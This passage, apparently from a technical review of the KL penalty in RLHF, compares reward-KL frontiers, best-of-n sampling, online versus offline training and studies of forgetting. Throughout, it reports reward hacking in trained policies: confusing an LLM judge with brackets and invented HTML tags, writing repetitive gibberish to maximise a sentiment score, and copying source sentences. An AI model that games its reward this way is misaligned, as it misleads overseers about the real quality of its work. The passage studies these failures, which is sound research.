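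| GSM8K with rules, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

AlpacaFarm is a set of general instructions. Results are win rates against reference answers, judged by GPT-4.1 Nano, which also supplied the preferences used to train the reward model. The penalty beat no regularization at every model size, by 8.6 points at 3B. Ackermann and colleagues stopped all of these runs early, based on their win rates during training, so the penalty should have added little if it were only a form of early stopping.

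The size of the advantage is uncertain, though. At 3B they tried only two penalty coefficients and one value of γ. At 1.5B they repeated the whole pipeline three times, including the reward model, and the win rate with the KL penalty ranged from 25.1% to 38.5%. That range is far wider than the gaps between methods, although gradient regularization beat the penalty in all three repeats.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that saw the correct answer and scored each reply from 1 to 5. Without regularization, the 1.5B policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. In the 0.5B runs, the policy learned to confuse the judge with large numbers of brackets and invented HTML tags. The penalty prevented the worst of this. But accuracy in the unregularized 0.5B run peaked early and then fell, so stopping training at the right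 time would also have avoided some of the damage.

When a rule, rather than a judge, checked the answers, the KL penalty lowered the 0.5B policy's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. The rule left much less to exploit, so the penalty had little reward hacking to prevent. Ackermann and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.05, carried over from other experiments without tuning, and a smaller one might have lowered accuracy less.

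Even with the rule-based reward, the unregularized policy focused too much on the part of the reward given for formatting. In a separate run on the harder MATH problems, a 1.5B policy without regularization kept improving on the easiest questions after step 250, but its accuracy on the hardest fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. With gradient regularization, accuracy on the hardest rose to 16.2%.

### Why resetting the reference beat lowering β

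Ackermann and colleagues also tested reference resets, which keep the KL penalty but replace the reference with the current policy, usually every 200 steps. On Reddit summaries judged by a gold reward model, resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1%. They also helped a larger Pythia and the smallest Qwen, but not the 1.5B Qwen, which got 82.0% with resets and 82.5% without. On AlpacaFarm at 3B, resets did worse than the ordinary penalty (49.2% against 52.8%).

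As with Zhang and Zhang's rounds, resetting the reference should in theory act like lowering β, so five rounds at β = 0.3 should match one long run at β = 0.06. When Ackermann and colleagues compared the two after 1,200 steps, the proxy rewards were close, as the theory predicts, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. The other fixed values of β they tried also gave lower gold reward than resets. A schedule that kept the original reference and divided β by the round number did better than any fixed value, but still not as well as resets.

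Their explanation depends on the path the policy takes rather than where it ends up. At the start of each round, the gradient grows sharply and the reward climbs. Once the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks, and so does the reward model's error on the policy's own replies. Resetting the reference model at that point anchors the policy in a region where the reward model is fairly accurate, and the next round starts from there. A lower β lets the policy move just as far, but the penalty keeps pulling it toward the original model instead of holding it in that region.

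This fits the measurements, but the form of the penalty may also contribute. The equivalence between resets and a lower β holds for a reverse KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues put TRL's standard estimate for GRPO, $k_3$, in the loss, and that penalty has a different target. In the earlier three-reply example, two rounds of such a penalty at β = 1 give the third reply 87% of the probability, and one round at β = 0.5 gives it 80%. So even perfect training wouldn't have made the two methods agree exactly. The difference in this example is small and doesn't show which policy would have the higher gold reward, so this probably isn't the full explanation.

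### What could reconcile the results

The results most likely disagree because the runs without a KL penalty were constrained to different degrees. Gao and colleagues used PPO with a built-in limit on each update. Liu, Yu and colleagues made several updates per batch with GRPO, which has a similar limit. Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch, so the limit never took effect, because the policy being updated was the one that wrote the replies. Their unpenalized policies were therefore less constrained, and adding a KL penalty could have a larger effect. Nobody has tested this directly by running the same sweep with and without the limit.

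The penalty's effect also depends on the kind of hack. At β = 0.05, the penalty is 2.3 for text that the policy makes $10^{20}$ times likelier than the reference does, but only 0.12 for text it makes 10 times likelier. If a hack earns one extra point of reward, the penalty outweighs the gain in the first case but not in the second. Brackets and made-up tags are closer to the first case, and long-windedness is closer to the second. If the reward model's errors are occasionally enormous, a hack can gain enough reward to outweigh even the larger penalty. Gradient regularization has a different weakness. Ackermann and colleagues note that it could favor a flat region where the proxy is wrong, and a steady preference for longer replies might create such a region.

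The penalty doesn't fix the reward in either case. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 paper, describes the penalty as a "last-resort hedge", because training still maximizes a wrong reward, just over a smaller set of policies. In the earlier exclamation mark example, a smaller KL budget leads to fewer rows of exclamation marks, but writing more of them is still the best way to raise the reward under any budget.

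Gao and colleagues' curves suggest how much a better reward model could help. Larger proxy reward models left $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ almost unchanged but lowered $\beta_{\text{RL}}$. In the invented example, lowering $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak gold reward from 20 nats to 106 and raises it from 1.79 to 3.09.

Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons could also help. If developers split a distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and retrain before each one, the formula predicts an extra $\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \ln k$ of gold reward, assuming the constants stay the same and the distances add up. Four stages covering the example's original distance of 4.48 would raise the gold reward from 1.79 to about 4.3. Gao and colleagues calculated this effect but didn't test it, and they expect the formula to fail when the stages become very short.

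## Comparing methods by reward gained per unit of KL

Most training methods can raise the reward by moving further from the reference model, so comparing them by reward alone tends to favor whichever moved furthest. Researchers therefore plot reward against KL and compare the upper edge of each method's points, called its reward–KL frontier.

In the earlier three-reply example, the reference and the targets at different values of β form the best possible frontier for that prompt. A policy above this frontier would earn more reward than some target at the same KL. Its penalized reward would then also be higher, which is impossible because the target maximizes penalized reward.

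### Drawing the curve

The best-known plot of the reward-KL frontier is in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The researchers trained 22 policies, starting from a fine-tuned GPT-2-large, to continue film reviews with positive sentiment. They used four target KLs for PPO (3, 6, 9 and 12), four values of β for DPO, and various settings for other methods. Every 100 training steps, they measured each policy's average reward and whole-reply KL on test prompts.

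This procedure takes points from different coefficients and different checkpoints. Final checkpoints show where each coefficient leads, while intermediate ones fill the gaps and can catch a peak that comes before the end of training. Reward and KL do not always rise steadily during a run. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the path of ordinary RLHF ends in a hook because the KL overshoots and then falls. Such a path can give two rewards at the same KL, and only the higher one belongs on the frontier.

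Picking the highest points means picking some that are high by luck. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares a new algorithm with PPO by varying the penalty coefficient and plotting each policy at the end of training. Reward did not rise steadily with KL, which the paper attributes to noise in training. Repeating runs with different seeds helps, as does choosing the best runs on one set of prompts and measuring them again on another.

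Reward and KL should be measured with the same held-out prompts, sampling temperature and length limit, since each can change the KL. The KL should be the average $k_1$ over whole replies, as in training logs, or the less noisy version that sums over the whole vocabulary at each position. $k_3$ is risky because it can understate the KL of a policy that has narrowed, which shifts that policy's curve to the left and makes it look better than it is.

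Which reward to plot against KL depends on the question. The proxy reward shows how well a method optimizes the reward it was given, and the best possible curve in that case is the one for the reward-tilted target. A gold reward shows whether the optimization was worth doing, and it can fall as KL grows.

### Reading it

If method A's curve of reward against KL lies above method B's at 5 nats, A gets more reward at that KL. Where the curves rise, A also needs less KL to reach the same reward. The comparison holds only over the range of KL where both methods have points, and if the curves cross, the better method depends on how much KL is acceptable. The plot doesn't show how much compute each method uses.

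A single ratio of reward gain to KL is a misleading way to compare methods, because reward rises more per nat at low KL than at high KL. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports a square-root relationship between reward and KL. Under that relationship, a policy that gains 1 unit at 1 nat would gain 2 units at 4 nats, so the same method would gain half as much per nat at the higher KL.

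Anthropic's researchers explain the square root by considering a small change to the starting policy. The reward changes in proportion to the size of the change, because the starting policy isn't yet optimized for that reward. The KL changes in proportion to the square of that size, because it starts at its minimum of zero. The reward therefore grows in proportion to the square root of the KL. They took the pattern as a sign that most of RLHF stays in this small-change region. They also guessed that the line relating reward to the square root of the KL might be an upper limit on reward.

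Mroueh (2024) proved a limit of this kind in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. The limit applies when the reward under the reference has sub-Gaussian tails, meaning that extreme scores are no more common than under some normal distribution. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, the limit is σ√(2·KL), the gain derived earlier, and the target reaches it exactly.

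For other rewards the law is only approximate. In the three-reply example, the target's gain divided by √KL rises from 0.91 at β = 1 to 1.20 at β = 0.25, because the best reply is rare and scores far above the rest. The law also applies only to the reward that training optimizes, not to the gold reward.

### The KL of best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling is a natural baseline for these plots, and its KL formula comes from a short calculation. Suppose that no two replies tie and that each one is very unlikely on its own. Rank the reference's replies by reward, and let $u$ be the fraction that a given reply beats. For a single draw, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws it has density $nu^{n-1}$, so

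$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The table gives some values. Its last two columns assume normally distributed rewards and measure gains in standard deviations.

| n | KL (nats) | Win rate over the reference | Gain from best-of-n | Best possible gain at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 1.77 | 1.92 |
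| 64 | 3.17 | 98% | 2.34 | 2.52 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | 3.24 | 3.44 |

The best of n replies has a win rate of n/(n+1) against one more reply drawn from the same model, because the best of all n + 1 replies is equally likely to be any of them.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula for best-of-n is only an upper bound, though papers had treated it as exact for years. Their simplest counterexample has two equally likely replies, one good and one bad. Even if best-of-n always returned the good one, its KL from the reference model would be ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, so the KL cannot exceed that however large n is. At n = 64 the formula gives 3.17 nats.

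The formula is accurate when repeated draws are rare. If no reply has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ, so n²δ should be far below 1. Long, open-ended replies usually meet this condition for moderate n, but short factual answers do not. Beirami and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" The formula was already loose at n of about 20 on the prompts with the least varied answers.

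They also propose an estimate of the KL that uses ε, the reference's probability for the reply that best-of-n selected. The estimate is close to the usual formula when nε is small, and close to ln(1/ε), the KL of always returning that reply, when nε is large. It followed the true KL closely in their numerical tests.

Any error in the formula overstates the KL and so places a best-of-n curve too far to the right. Published comparisons that used the formula may therefore have made best-of-n look less efficient than it is, though it still often gained more reward per unit of KL than the other methods.

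### Why best-of-n is hard to beat

With normally distributed rewards, best-of-n gets between 91% and 94% of the best possible gain in the table because it changes probabilities in much the same way as the target does. The target multiplies each reply's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, which rises with the reward, and best-of-n multiplies it by $nu^{n-1}$, which rises with the rank. Both factors depend only on the reply's score, so neither adds KL through changes unrelated to the reward.

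The two multipliers are identical when the reward is $b + c \ln u$, with constants $b$ and $c$, because $e^{r/\beta}$ is then proportional to $u^{n-1}$ at β = c/(n−1). *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that this is the only case of exact agreement when rewards never tie. Under such a reward, scores are most concentrated just below a maximum and become exponentially rarer further down.

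For very long replies, *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that best-of-n and the KL-constrained optimum become equivalent under strong assumptions about how the model generates text. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend this to models in which each token depends on recent ones. The reward must be a sum of local scores, and n must grow exponentially with length. At 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token reply would need about 22,000 draws. The theorems are reassuring but provide little evidence about how an ordinary best-of-16 behaves.

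Best-of-n does worse when a few rare replies are much better than the rest, because it uses only the order of the scores, not the gaps between them. In the three-reply example, best-of-4 has a true KL of 0.48 nats and raises the expected reward by 0.53. The target with the same KL raises it by 0.66, because it puts more probability on the rare reply that scores 3. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) similarly finds that, among methods that sample from the reference and score the results, best-of-n is close to optimal for win rate but not for expected reward.

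How close it comes with real models is an empirical question. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, estimated the best possible curve for a safety task and a summarization task. They start from an exact identity for the target's gain:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi^*)\big]$$

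This follows from writing the reward as $\beta \ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant and averaging it under each model. At β = 1 in the three-reply example, the two KLs are 0.27 and 0.20, and the gain is their sum, 0.47. To estimate the curve without training anything, they draw replies from the reference and weight each by $e^{r/\beta}$, much as Ziegler and colleagues did in 2019.

Best-of-n stayed close to the estimated limit on both tasks, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well below it. The trained policies therefore moved further from the reference model than they needed to for the reward they gained. However, reweighting N samples cannot represent a KL above ln N, so an estimate from 1,000 samples reaches only 6.9 nats. A policy that produces good replies missing from the sample can also do better than the estimate suggests.

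### DPO, PPO and training on fresh replies

On the sentiment task in *Direct Preference Optimization*, DPO earned the highest reward at every KL. It beat even a version of PPO trained on the true reward (the sentiment classifier used for scoring), so errors in a learned reward model can't explain PPO's lower curve. DPO and PPO are meant to optimize the same objective, so the gap mostly reflects how well each one optimized it in these runs. More training might have narrowed the gap, as it did in Ziegler and colleagues' similar sentiment experiment.

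DPO normally learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, whereas PPO learns from replies that the policy has just generated. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, isolated that difference by training both offline and online policies with IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared loss. The offline policies trained on fixed pairs. The online policies generated new pairs during training, and a proxy preference model labeled the preferred reply in each pair. An 11-billion-parameter gold model labeled the original data and evaluated the final policies, most of which had 770 million parameters.

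On all four datasets (summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and chat), performance rose and then fell as KL increased. Online training generally had a higher win rate than offline training at the same KL. Its best policies also beat the best offline ones on every dataset, by more on summarization and helpfulness than on the other two. Offline training had the advantage in tuning, because Tang and colleagues pooled offline runs over several learning rates, coefficients and training lengths but took the online curve from one fixed setting.

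To test whether online training won only because it saw more varied replies, they trained offline on all the pairs from an online run, shuffled. This barely narrowed the gap, except on the chat data. Training offline on pairs written by a finished online policy helped even less, although those replies were much better than the originals. Including replies from the starting model, which are close to what the policy writes early in training, helped most. These results suggest that the advantage of online training comes from using the policy's current replies.

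The KL measurements used one reply to each of 256 prompts, but only 32 prompts for the 3-billion-parameter policies. If the per-reply values had a standard deviation of 5 nats, the standard error would be about 0.3 nats with 256 prompts, which is small enough to detect large gaps between curves, and about 0.9 nats with 32.

### Whether KL measures the amount of optimization

Some researchers use KL to measure how hard a method has optimized the reward, but it doesn't work well for comparing different methods. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to later lower it. Best-of-n always samples near the starting policy, so its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. PPO builds each update on the last one, and without a penalty its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

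When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO at first needed a somewhat higher proxy reward to match best-of-n's gold reward, but it peaked at a higher gold reward. If KL measured the amount of optimization, the curves should also have matched when plotted against KL. They concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods, and gave two reasons.

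A policy can move away from the reference in ways that don't affect the reward. Suppose a reply involves ten choices, each between two equally good wordings, and the reference picks either wording with equal probability. A policy that always makes the same ten choices has a KL of 10 ln 2, or 6.9 nats, which is more than the KL of best-of-1,000 sampling. Yet its proxy and gold rewards are the same as the reference's.

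A change that adds little to the average KL can still matter a great deal if it is concentrated on a few prompts. Suppose that on 1% of prompts a policy always gives a reply to which the reference assigns a probability of one in a million, and that it matches the reference everywhere else. The KL is 13.8 nats on the affected prompts but only 0.14 on average. The average would be just as low if the reply were dangerous.

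Some comparisons at equal KL are still useful despite these examples. Gao and colleagues found clean trends for a single method and a single reference, such as gold rewards that peak at nearly the same KL for policies of two sizes. Comparing different methods also makes sense when the question is how well they solve the penalized objective. That objective penalizes every nat, whether or not it raises reward, so PPO fails to optimize it when it moves away from the reference without gaining reward. The results of Monteiro Paes and colleagues and the DPO frontier are sound as answers to that question. Tang and colleagues' finding about peak performance is safer still, because comparing peaks doesn't require a KL axis.

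Two methods at 10 nats have not necessarily optimized equally hard, and a KL that is safe for one may not be safe for another. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n needs about 60,000 draws to reach 10 nats and would need more than a billion to reach 20. Plotting gold reward against proxy reward is a better way to compare overoptimization across methods.

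### A checklist for published plots

- Do all the policies share one reference model? Tang and colleagues warn that KLs for their different policy sizes are not comparable, because each size started from its own fine-tuned model.
- Does the axis show the KL from that reference? In the DAR plots by He and colleagues, part of the distance is from the current policy.
- Is the KL summed over whole replies, and is it a raw measurement? In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 in online DPO raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122 Elo points. The KL values had been smoothed before plotting, and the paper rightly declines to read a precise frontier or a safe threshold from them.
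- Does each method have a curve, or only a dot? *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) calls its method, RGPO, "Pareto-dominant" because it had the highest reward and the lowest KL of three online methods (0.364, against 0.434 for PPO and 0.778 for GRPO). Each method had three seeds at one setting. RGPO beat those particular runs, but a better-tuned PPO might lie elsewhere.
- Did the baselines get as many runs and as much tuning as the new method? The upper edge of 20 noisy runs will usually be higher than the upper edge of four, even if the methods are equally good.
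- Which reward is on the vertical axis? If it is the one used in training, a higher curve may mean only that the method is better at exploiting the reward model.
- If best-of-n is on the plot, where did its KL come from? With short or predictable replies, the usual formula can place its curve much too far to the right.

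## Keeping text fluent and earlier abilities intact

A policy can earn a high reward even if its text no longer resembles natural language or it loses skills that aren't needed for the training prompts. The reward doesn't measure either problem. Developers use the KL penalty to counter both, but the evidence that it works is much stronger for fluency than for skills.

### What training without the penalty produces

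Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without a KL penalty to continue book excerpts, using a sentiment classifier's log odds as the reward. The policy reached an average score of about 8, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability that the text is positive. In the published samples, the policy continued every excerpt with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

A second policy was trained with an entropy bonus instead of the KL penalty. Its continuations varied a little more and scored just as high, but they were still gibberish ("Love this ride instantly tightly"). The KL penalty combines an entropy bonus with a reward for text that is likely under the reference model, and that reward seems to be what protects fluency.

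The penalty is also large for gibberish, because almost every token in it is improbable under the reference model. Suppose the reference gives each token a probability of one in 10,000. If the policy always writes the same 24-token string of gibberish, the log ratio is 24 × 9.2, or about 221 nats. At β = 0.05, that subtracts about 11 from the reward, which is more than the sentiment score of 8.

Natasha Jaques's melody network had drifted far from real songs when it trained on music rules alone. Her later paper *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) trained dialogue models on a fixed batch of recorded conversations, with a reward based on signs that the human was responding well. Models trained with a KL penalty toward the pretrained model wrote plausible sentences while becoming more polite and cheerful. People rated them significantly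 higher than models trained without the penalty, which moved further from the pretrained model and wrote less realistic language. None of the models learned from fresh samples of their own replies, so such sampling can't explain why the penalized models' language stayed plausible.

### The sign-flip bug

Ziegler and colleagues also tested the penalty by accident. While reorganizing their code, they introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so training favored the continuations people liked least. They note that a reversed reward would usually produce incoherent text. If the code negates the combined reward, $r - \beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the penalty becomes a bonus for moving away from the reference.

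But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. Their description is brief, but it makes sense if the penalty changed sign twice:

$$-\Big(r + \beta \ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big) = -r - \beta \ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

The reward's sign was flipped, but the KL penalty was intact. The target distribution was therefore proportional to the reference distribution multiplied by $e^{-r/\beta}$, so garbled text stayed unlikely while the readable continuations with the lowest reward became the most likely.

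The labelers' instructions told them to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the policy soon produced only such text, even when given an innocent excerpt. The researchers were asleep during training and found out only after it had finished. The penalty kept the text readable but did not improve its content.

Their summarization policies had a milder version of the same problem. The policies trained on 60,000 human labels copied whole sentences from the source without being told to, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Copied sentences are fluent and usually true, and labelers preferred these summaries to the human-written ones, perhaps because copying is quick to check. Neither the reward nor the penalty did much to discourage copying.

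### Fluency without relying on the penalty

A model can also lose fluency by imitating bad examples. Many languages have no large collection of example replies written by native speakers, so developers often fine-tune on machine translations from English, which carry over unnatural phrasing. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, tested an alternative in Norwegian. They took an 11-billion-parameter model already trained on a lot of native Norwegian text and fine-tuned it briefly on 1,000 English conversations. They then used reinforcement learning on Norwegian prompts, with another language model judging the replies.

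The judge only had to recognize which of the policy's replies were better. It was not a fluent writer of Norwegian and was not instructed to reward fluency. The policy learned from its own replies, so it was never trained to imitate translated ones. Five native speakers compared the policy's fluency with that of a model fine-tuned on translated replies, and preferred the policy in 67.5% of comparisons.

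Samuel and colleagues credit on-policy sampling, in which the policy learns from replies it has just written. But their reinforcement learning run also had a reverse KL penalty, which the fine-tuned model lacked, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. It does show that a better training signal for content need not come from fluent text. They also found it critical to avoid even small quantities of translated replies.

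Another proposal, *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026), keeps the reference model but drops the penalty on the whole text. It gives zero reward to any text whose least likely tokens have too low an average log probability under the reference. For example, the reference might give every token in one 20-token text a probability of 0.2, while in another it gives 18 tokens a probability of 0.5 and the other two one in 100,000. The total log probabilities are similar, at −32 and −36, but the two least likely tokens average −1.6 in the first text and −11.5 in the second. A threshold between those two averages would reject only the second text. The model could still drift any distance from the reference as long as its text stayed above the threshold, so the threshold can replace the penalty only as a check on fluency.

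### What InstructGPT lost

Fluent text is weak evidence that a model can still translate French or answer questions about a passage. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on public benchmarks and found that reinforcement learning had made it worse at several of them, a loss they call an "alignment tax". The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in each prompt.

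| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible ending (accuracy) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, questions that need counting or arithmetic (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The PPO model lost nearly 18 points on SQuADv2 even though it sampled its own replies and had a KL penalty with β = 0.02. (The SFT column is a separate baseline and not the exact model from which PPO started, so it gives only a rough idea of how much was lost at each stage.)

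Ouyang and colleagues found that increasing β didn't fully restore the scores on DROP and SQuADv2. They tested values up to 2, 100 times their usual value, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with the original GPT-3 as the reference. The increase also sharply reduced the reward on validation prompts. Using the fine-tuned model as the reference gave similar results.

A likely reason is that the code measures the reverse KL only on the policy's replies to customers' prompts. Weight changes that keep the policy close to GPT-3 on those prompts can still make it worse at reading comprehension or translating French, and the penalty would not measure that loss.

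Ouyang and colleagues had more success by adding a second term to the objective:

$$\text{penalized reward} + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining data}}\big[\ln \pi(x)\big]$$

At each step, the code also trains the policy to predict text from GPT-3's original training data, with a weight of γ = 27.8. This amounts to lowering the *forward* KL from the pretraining text to the policy. That KL is averaged over text people put on the web, not over the policy's own replies, so it covers many subjects and formats missing from the customers' prompts. The last column of the table shows the result. Labelers liked the replies about as much as before, but training took twice as long because it used eight pretraining examples for every reply.

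The pretraining term restored only part of the lost performance. When the prompt contained no worked examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, while PPO scored 13.1 without the term and 15.2 with it. The scores also fell again when the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained for twice as long.

Pretraining text can bring back bad habits along with skills. TruthfulQA asks questions that tempt a model to repeat common misconceptions. In one version of the test, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 gave truthful and informative answers 19% of the time. PPO raised this to 52%, but with the pretraining term the figure was only 29%. (Another way to recover lost abilities is to average the trained weights with earlier ones.)

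### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) report in *RL's Razor* that the KL on the training prompts predicts forgetting, which is surprising if a penalty on those prompts doesn't reliably protect other skills. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, either by supervised fine-tuning or by GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They measured forgetting on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, instruction following and coding.

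One study trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs that GRPO and supervised fine-tuning achieved between learning a new task and keeping old abilities. As GRPO improved on the new task, its scores on the old benchmarks barely changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only by losing old abilities, most sharply in mathematics.

The often-quoted R² of 0.96 comes from a much smaller experiment. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a three-layer network to classify pictures of clothing and to identify handwritten digits as odd or even. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it had forgotten about clothing. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many policies could be perfectly accurate. The team also measured the forward KL from the starting network to the trained one on the new task's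 inputs. A quadratic curve in this KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods.

Reverse KL did nearly as well, at 93%, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. For the language models, the fit with forward KL was still strong, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to noise in their estimates.

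One experiment tested whether the KL mattered more than the algorithm by using supervised fine-tuning with labels that were perfectly accurate and as close as possible to the starting network's own choices. With these labels, supervised fine-tuning forgot even less than reinforcement learning did. To see how equally accurate labels can differ in KL, suppose a model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and wrong answers the remaining 0.6. The nearest perfectly accurate policy keeps the 3:1 ratio between the correct answers, giving them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and its reverse KL from the starting model is 0.92 nats. Labels that always pick the second answer are just as accurate but lead to a KL of 2.30 nats.

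Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, even without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the accurate policy nearest the starting model, measured here in reverse KL. The proof treats each update as a nearly exact fit to the correct samples and makes assumptions about the policy that neural networks don't generally meet. Real training can miss such a target, as when GX-Chen and colleagues' runs collapsed onto one of two equally rewarded answers.

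Shenfeld and colleagues then tested what keeps the KL small. On the chemistry questions, they compared GRPO with a simpler on-policy method that learns only from correct replies, and compared supervised fine-tuning with an offline method that also learns from wrong replies. Both on-policy methods kept more of the old abilities and had a smaller KL than the offline methods, while learning from wrong replies made little difference.

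### Retaining by Doing

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested the KL penalty. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the number puzzle Countdown. They then measured the average drop in accuracy on the other tasks, competition mathematics and two safety tests.

After supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's MMLU answers, Llama 3.1 8B gained 11.1 points on MMLU but lost 38.5 points elsewhere. With GRPO, it gained 14.6 points on MMLU and lost nothing elsewhere. Supervised fine-tuning on Countdown also harmed the same model's ordinary conversation, cutting its AlpacaEval win rate from 41.6% to zero. After GRPO, the win rate was 42.0%.

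Those GRPO runs had a reverse KL penalty with β = 0.05. Chen and colleagues repeated them without the penalty (β = 0) and found a similar balance of gains and losses, except for the Llama models on IFEval. As in Ackermann and colleagues' runs, GRPO's limit on the size of updates never took effect. The models therefore needed neither the penalty nor the limit to retain most of the earlier abilities that they kept.

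They also found that supervised fine-tuning on the starting model's own correct answers still caused severe forgetting. Forgetting was mild or absent when they used the current model to generate new answers at the start of each pass through the data. The answers need to be regenerated as the policy changes, though apparently not at every step.

The result for the model's own answers seems to conflict with *RL's Razor*, because keeping only a model's correct answers gives samples from the nearest accurate policy. But Chen and colleagues sampled only five answers per prompt before filtering, and training repeatedly on a few samples can move a model far from the distribution they came from. Their measurements for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen suggest that this happened. The KL here is the forward KL on the trained task, the same direction Shenfeld and colleagues used, and the drops are in percentage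 points.

| Training method | IFEval: KL | IFEval: drop | MMLU: KL | MMLU: drop | Countdown: KL | Countdown: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a larger model's answers | 47.8 | 6.2 | 9.2 | 11.9 | 846.6 | 29.5 |
| SFT on the model's own first answers | 25.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 14.0 | 896.1 | 19.5 |
| GRPO | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

GRPO had the smallest KL and the smallest drop on every task, as *RL's Razor* predicts. The prediction fails between the two kinds of supervised fine-tuning on MMLU and Countdown, where the model with the larger KL had the smaller drop. KL predicts the drop even less well across tasks. GRPO on Countdown had a KL of 34.9 and lost 0.9 points, while fine-tuning on the model's own MMLU answers had a KL of only 3.0 and lost 14 points.

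Across all the models, methods and tasks measured, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, or an R² of about 0.27 for a straight line. Each KL estimate used only 100 examples, so noise probably lowered the correlation. Even so, a given KL on one task is a poor predictor of how much a model will forget after training on another.

They explain the difference between the methods using a second KL, between the policy and the best policy for the new task. According to Lambert, supervised fine-tuning samples from the target and lowers the forward KL, while reinforcement learning samples from the policy and lowers the reverse KL. Researchers often expect the reverse KL to cause more forgetting, because it lets a policy abandon some of its old behavior.

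Chen and colleagues simulated this with bell curves. When the policy was a single curve that had to move from old knowledge to a new task, reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. When the policy had two curves, reinforcement learning could move the one nearer the new task and leave the curve for old knowledge in place, while supervised fine-tuning pulled probability away from it. A language model is probably closer to the second case. But when the new task was far enough from anything the policy already did, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting.

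### What the penalty adds to on-policy sampling

On-policy sampling explains most of the retention in these two papers, but it isn't always enough. The policy that Ziegler and colleagues trained without a KL penalty also learned from its own fresh replies, and it ended up writing "easily easily easily".

The reward probably accounts for much of the difference. A right-or-wrong check gives no extra reward once an answer is correct, and gibberish rarely passes it, whereas the sentiment classifier kept giving higher scores as the text got stranger. On-policy sampling starts with replies the model already writes, but many small updates can still move the model far from them if the reward keeps rising in a bad direction. An explicit KL penalty grows as the model moves further from the reference model.

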